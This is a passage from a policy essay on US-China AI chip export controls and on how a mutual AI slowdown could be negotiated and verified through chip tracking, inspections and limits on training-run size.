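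### Chips as something to trade

Controls give Washington leverage only if Beijing wants the chips and Washington is willing to allow access to them. Beijing has already shown that it places little value on permission to buy the H200. Nvidia's newest chips, or use of the overseas data centres that Moonshot relied on, would be a much better offer, but the two leaders announced no deal that exchanged access to chips for limits on AI. China can also withhold rare earths, metals that many electronic products need, and the dispute over those supplies is unresolved.

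Monitored rental would be a safer concession than chip sales, because chips keep working after a buyer breaks the agreement. Chinese companies could use advanced chips in third countries, where inspectors could check what they were running. BIS could allow this under the November rule by granting licences. China would get less than if it owned the chips but more than it has now, and the United States could reverse the arrangement within hours.

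### What a mutual slowdown would need

If both countries stopped at about the same level of AI ability, American developers could take time over safety without needing a lead. Amodei's September plan ends with global coordination of this kind. Researchers who fear that superintelligence could cause human extinction have proposed going much further. Under their proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips, check how their owners use them and restrict dangerous research, but people could keep using today's AI.

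*Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (Wong, 2026) suggests easier steps, including joint risk assessments and more academic collaboration. These steps would not slow either country down, but if Amodei is right about what persuades governments, evidence produced jointly by Chinese and American scientists might persuade Beijing more than a warning from Anthropic would.

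Chips are the natural thing to count when checking an agreement to slow down, because a large training run needs thousands of them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the export controls partly to "compute governance", the idea of governing AI through the chips it needs, and blames zero-sum thinking for trapping the United States and China in a struggle. Compute governance could also help them out of it, because chips that report their location and records of what each data centre has run would be as useful for checking a treaty as for catching smugglers.

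However, export controls have also created a large stock of smuggled chips that nobody can count. If all the chips in Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggling ran together at a third of full speed, they could do the computation used to train Grok 4 in about two weeks. They would draw nearly a gigawatt of power, so China would find it hard to hide them all in one place. An amnesty for owners who registered smuggled chips might help verification more than further prosecutions would.

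Inspections would have to cover both countries. The United States has seven times as much compute as China, so most of the inspecting would take place in American data centres. An administration that wants the lead for military reasons may find that harder to accept than anything it asks of China.

Any limit would also become less effective over time. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given model tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take 10,000 in a year and 1,000 in two. A secret project would soon be small enough to hide. A limit on large experiments would slow these improvements, but an agreement that lasted for years would still have to lower its limit repeatedly or restrict the research itself, which is much harder for inspectors to check than the number of chips.

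Both governments already have some of the powers they would need to enforce a slowdown. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* reports that Washington uses export controls to decide who can access the most capable American models, while Beijing is moving towards requiring its best models to stay closed. Each does this to protect itself from the other, but a government that can keep a model from the public could probably also enforce a joint limit on building the next one.

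A slowdown and chip controls can therefore coexist. Limits on chipmaking tools would reduce the number of new Chinese chips that inspectors might miss. If the agreement collapsed, the United States would still have its advantage in compute and could rebuild its lead. This would make the agreement less risky for Washington, but China would have little reason to sign an agreement that only kept it behind.

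An equal limit on the largest training run would let both countries train models of the same size, and the United States would use its extra chips to serve customers and run more copies of its models. In return for agreeing, China would gain near-equality at the frontier, which it has not achieved through years of smuggling and distillation. The United States would have to give up most of the lead in models that the controls are meant to protect.
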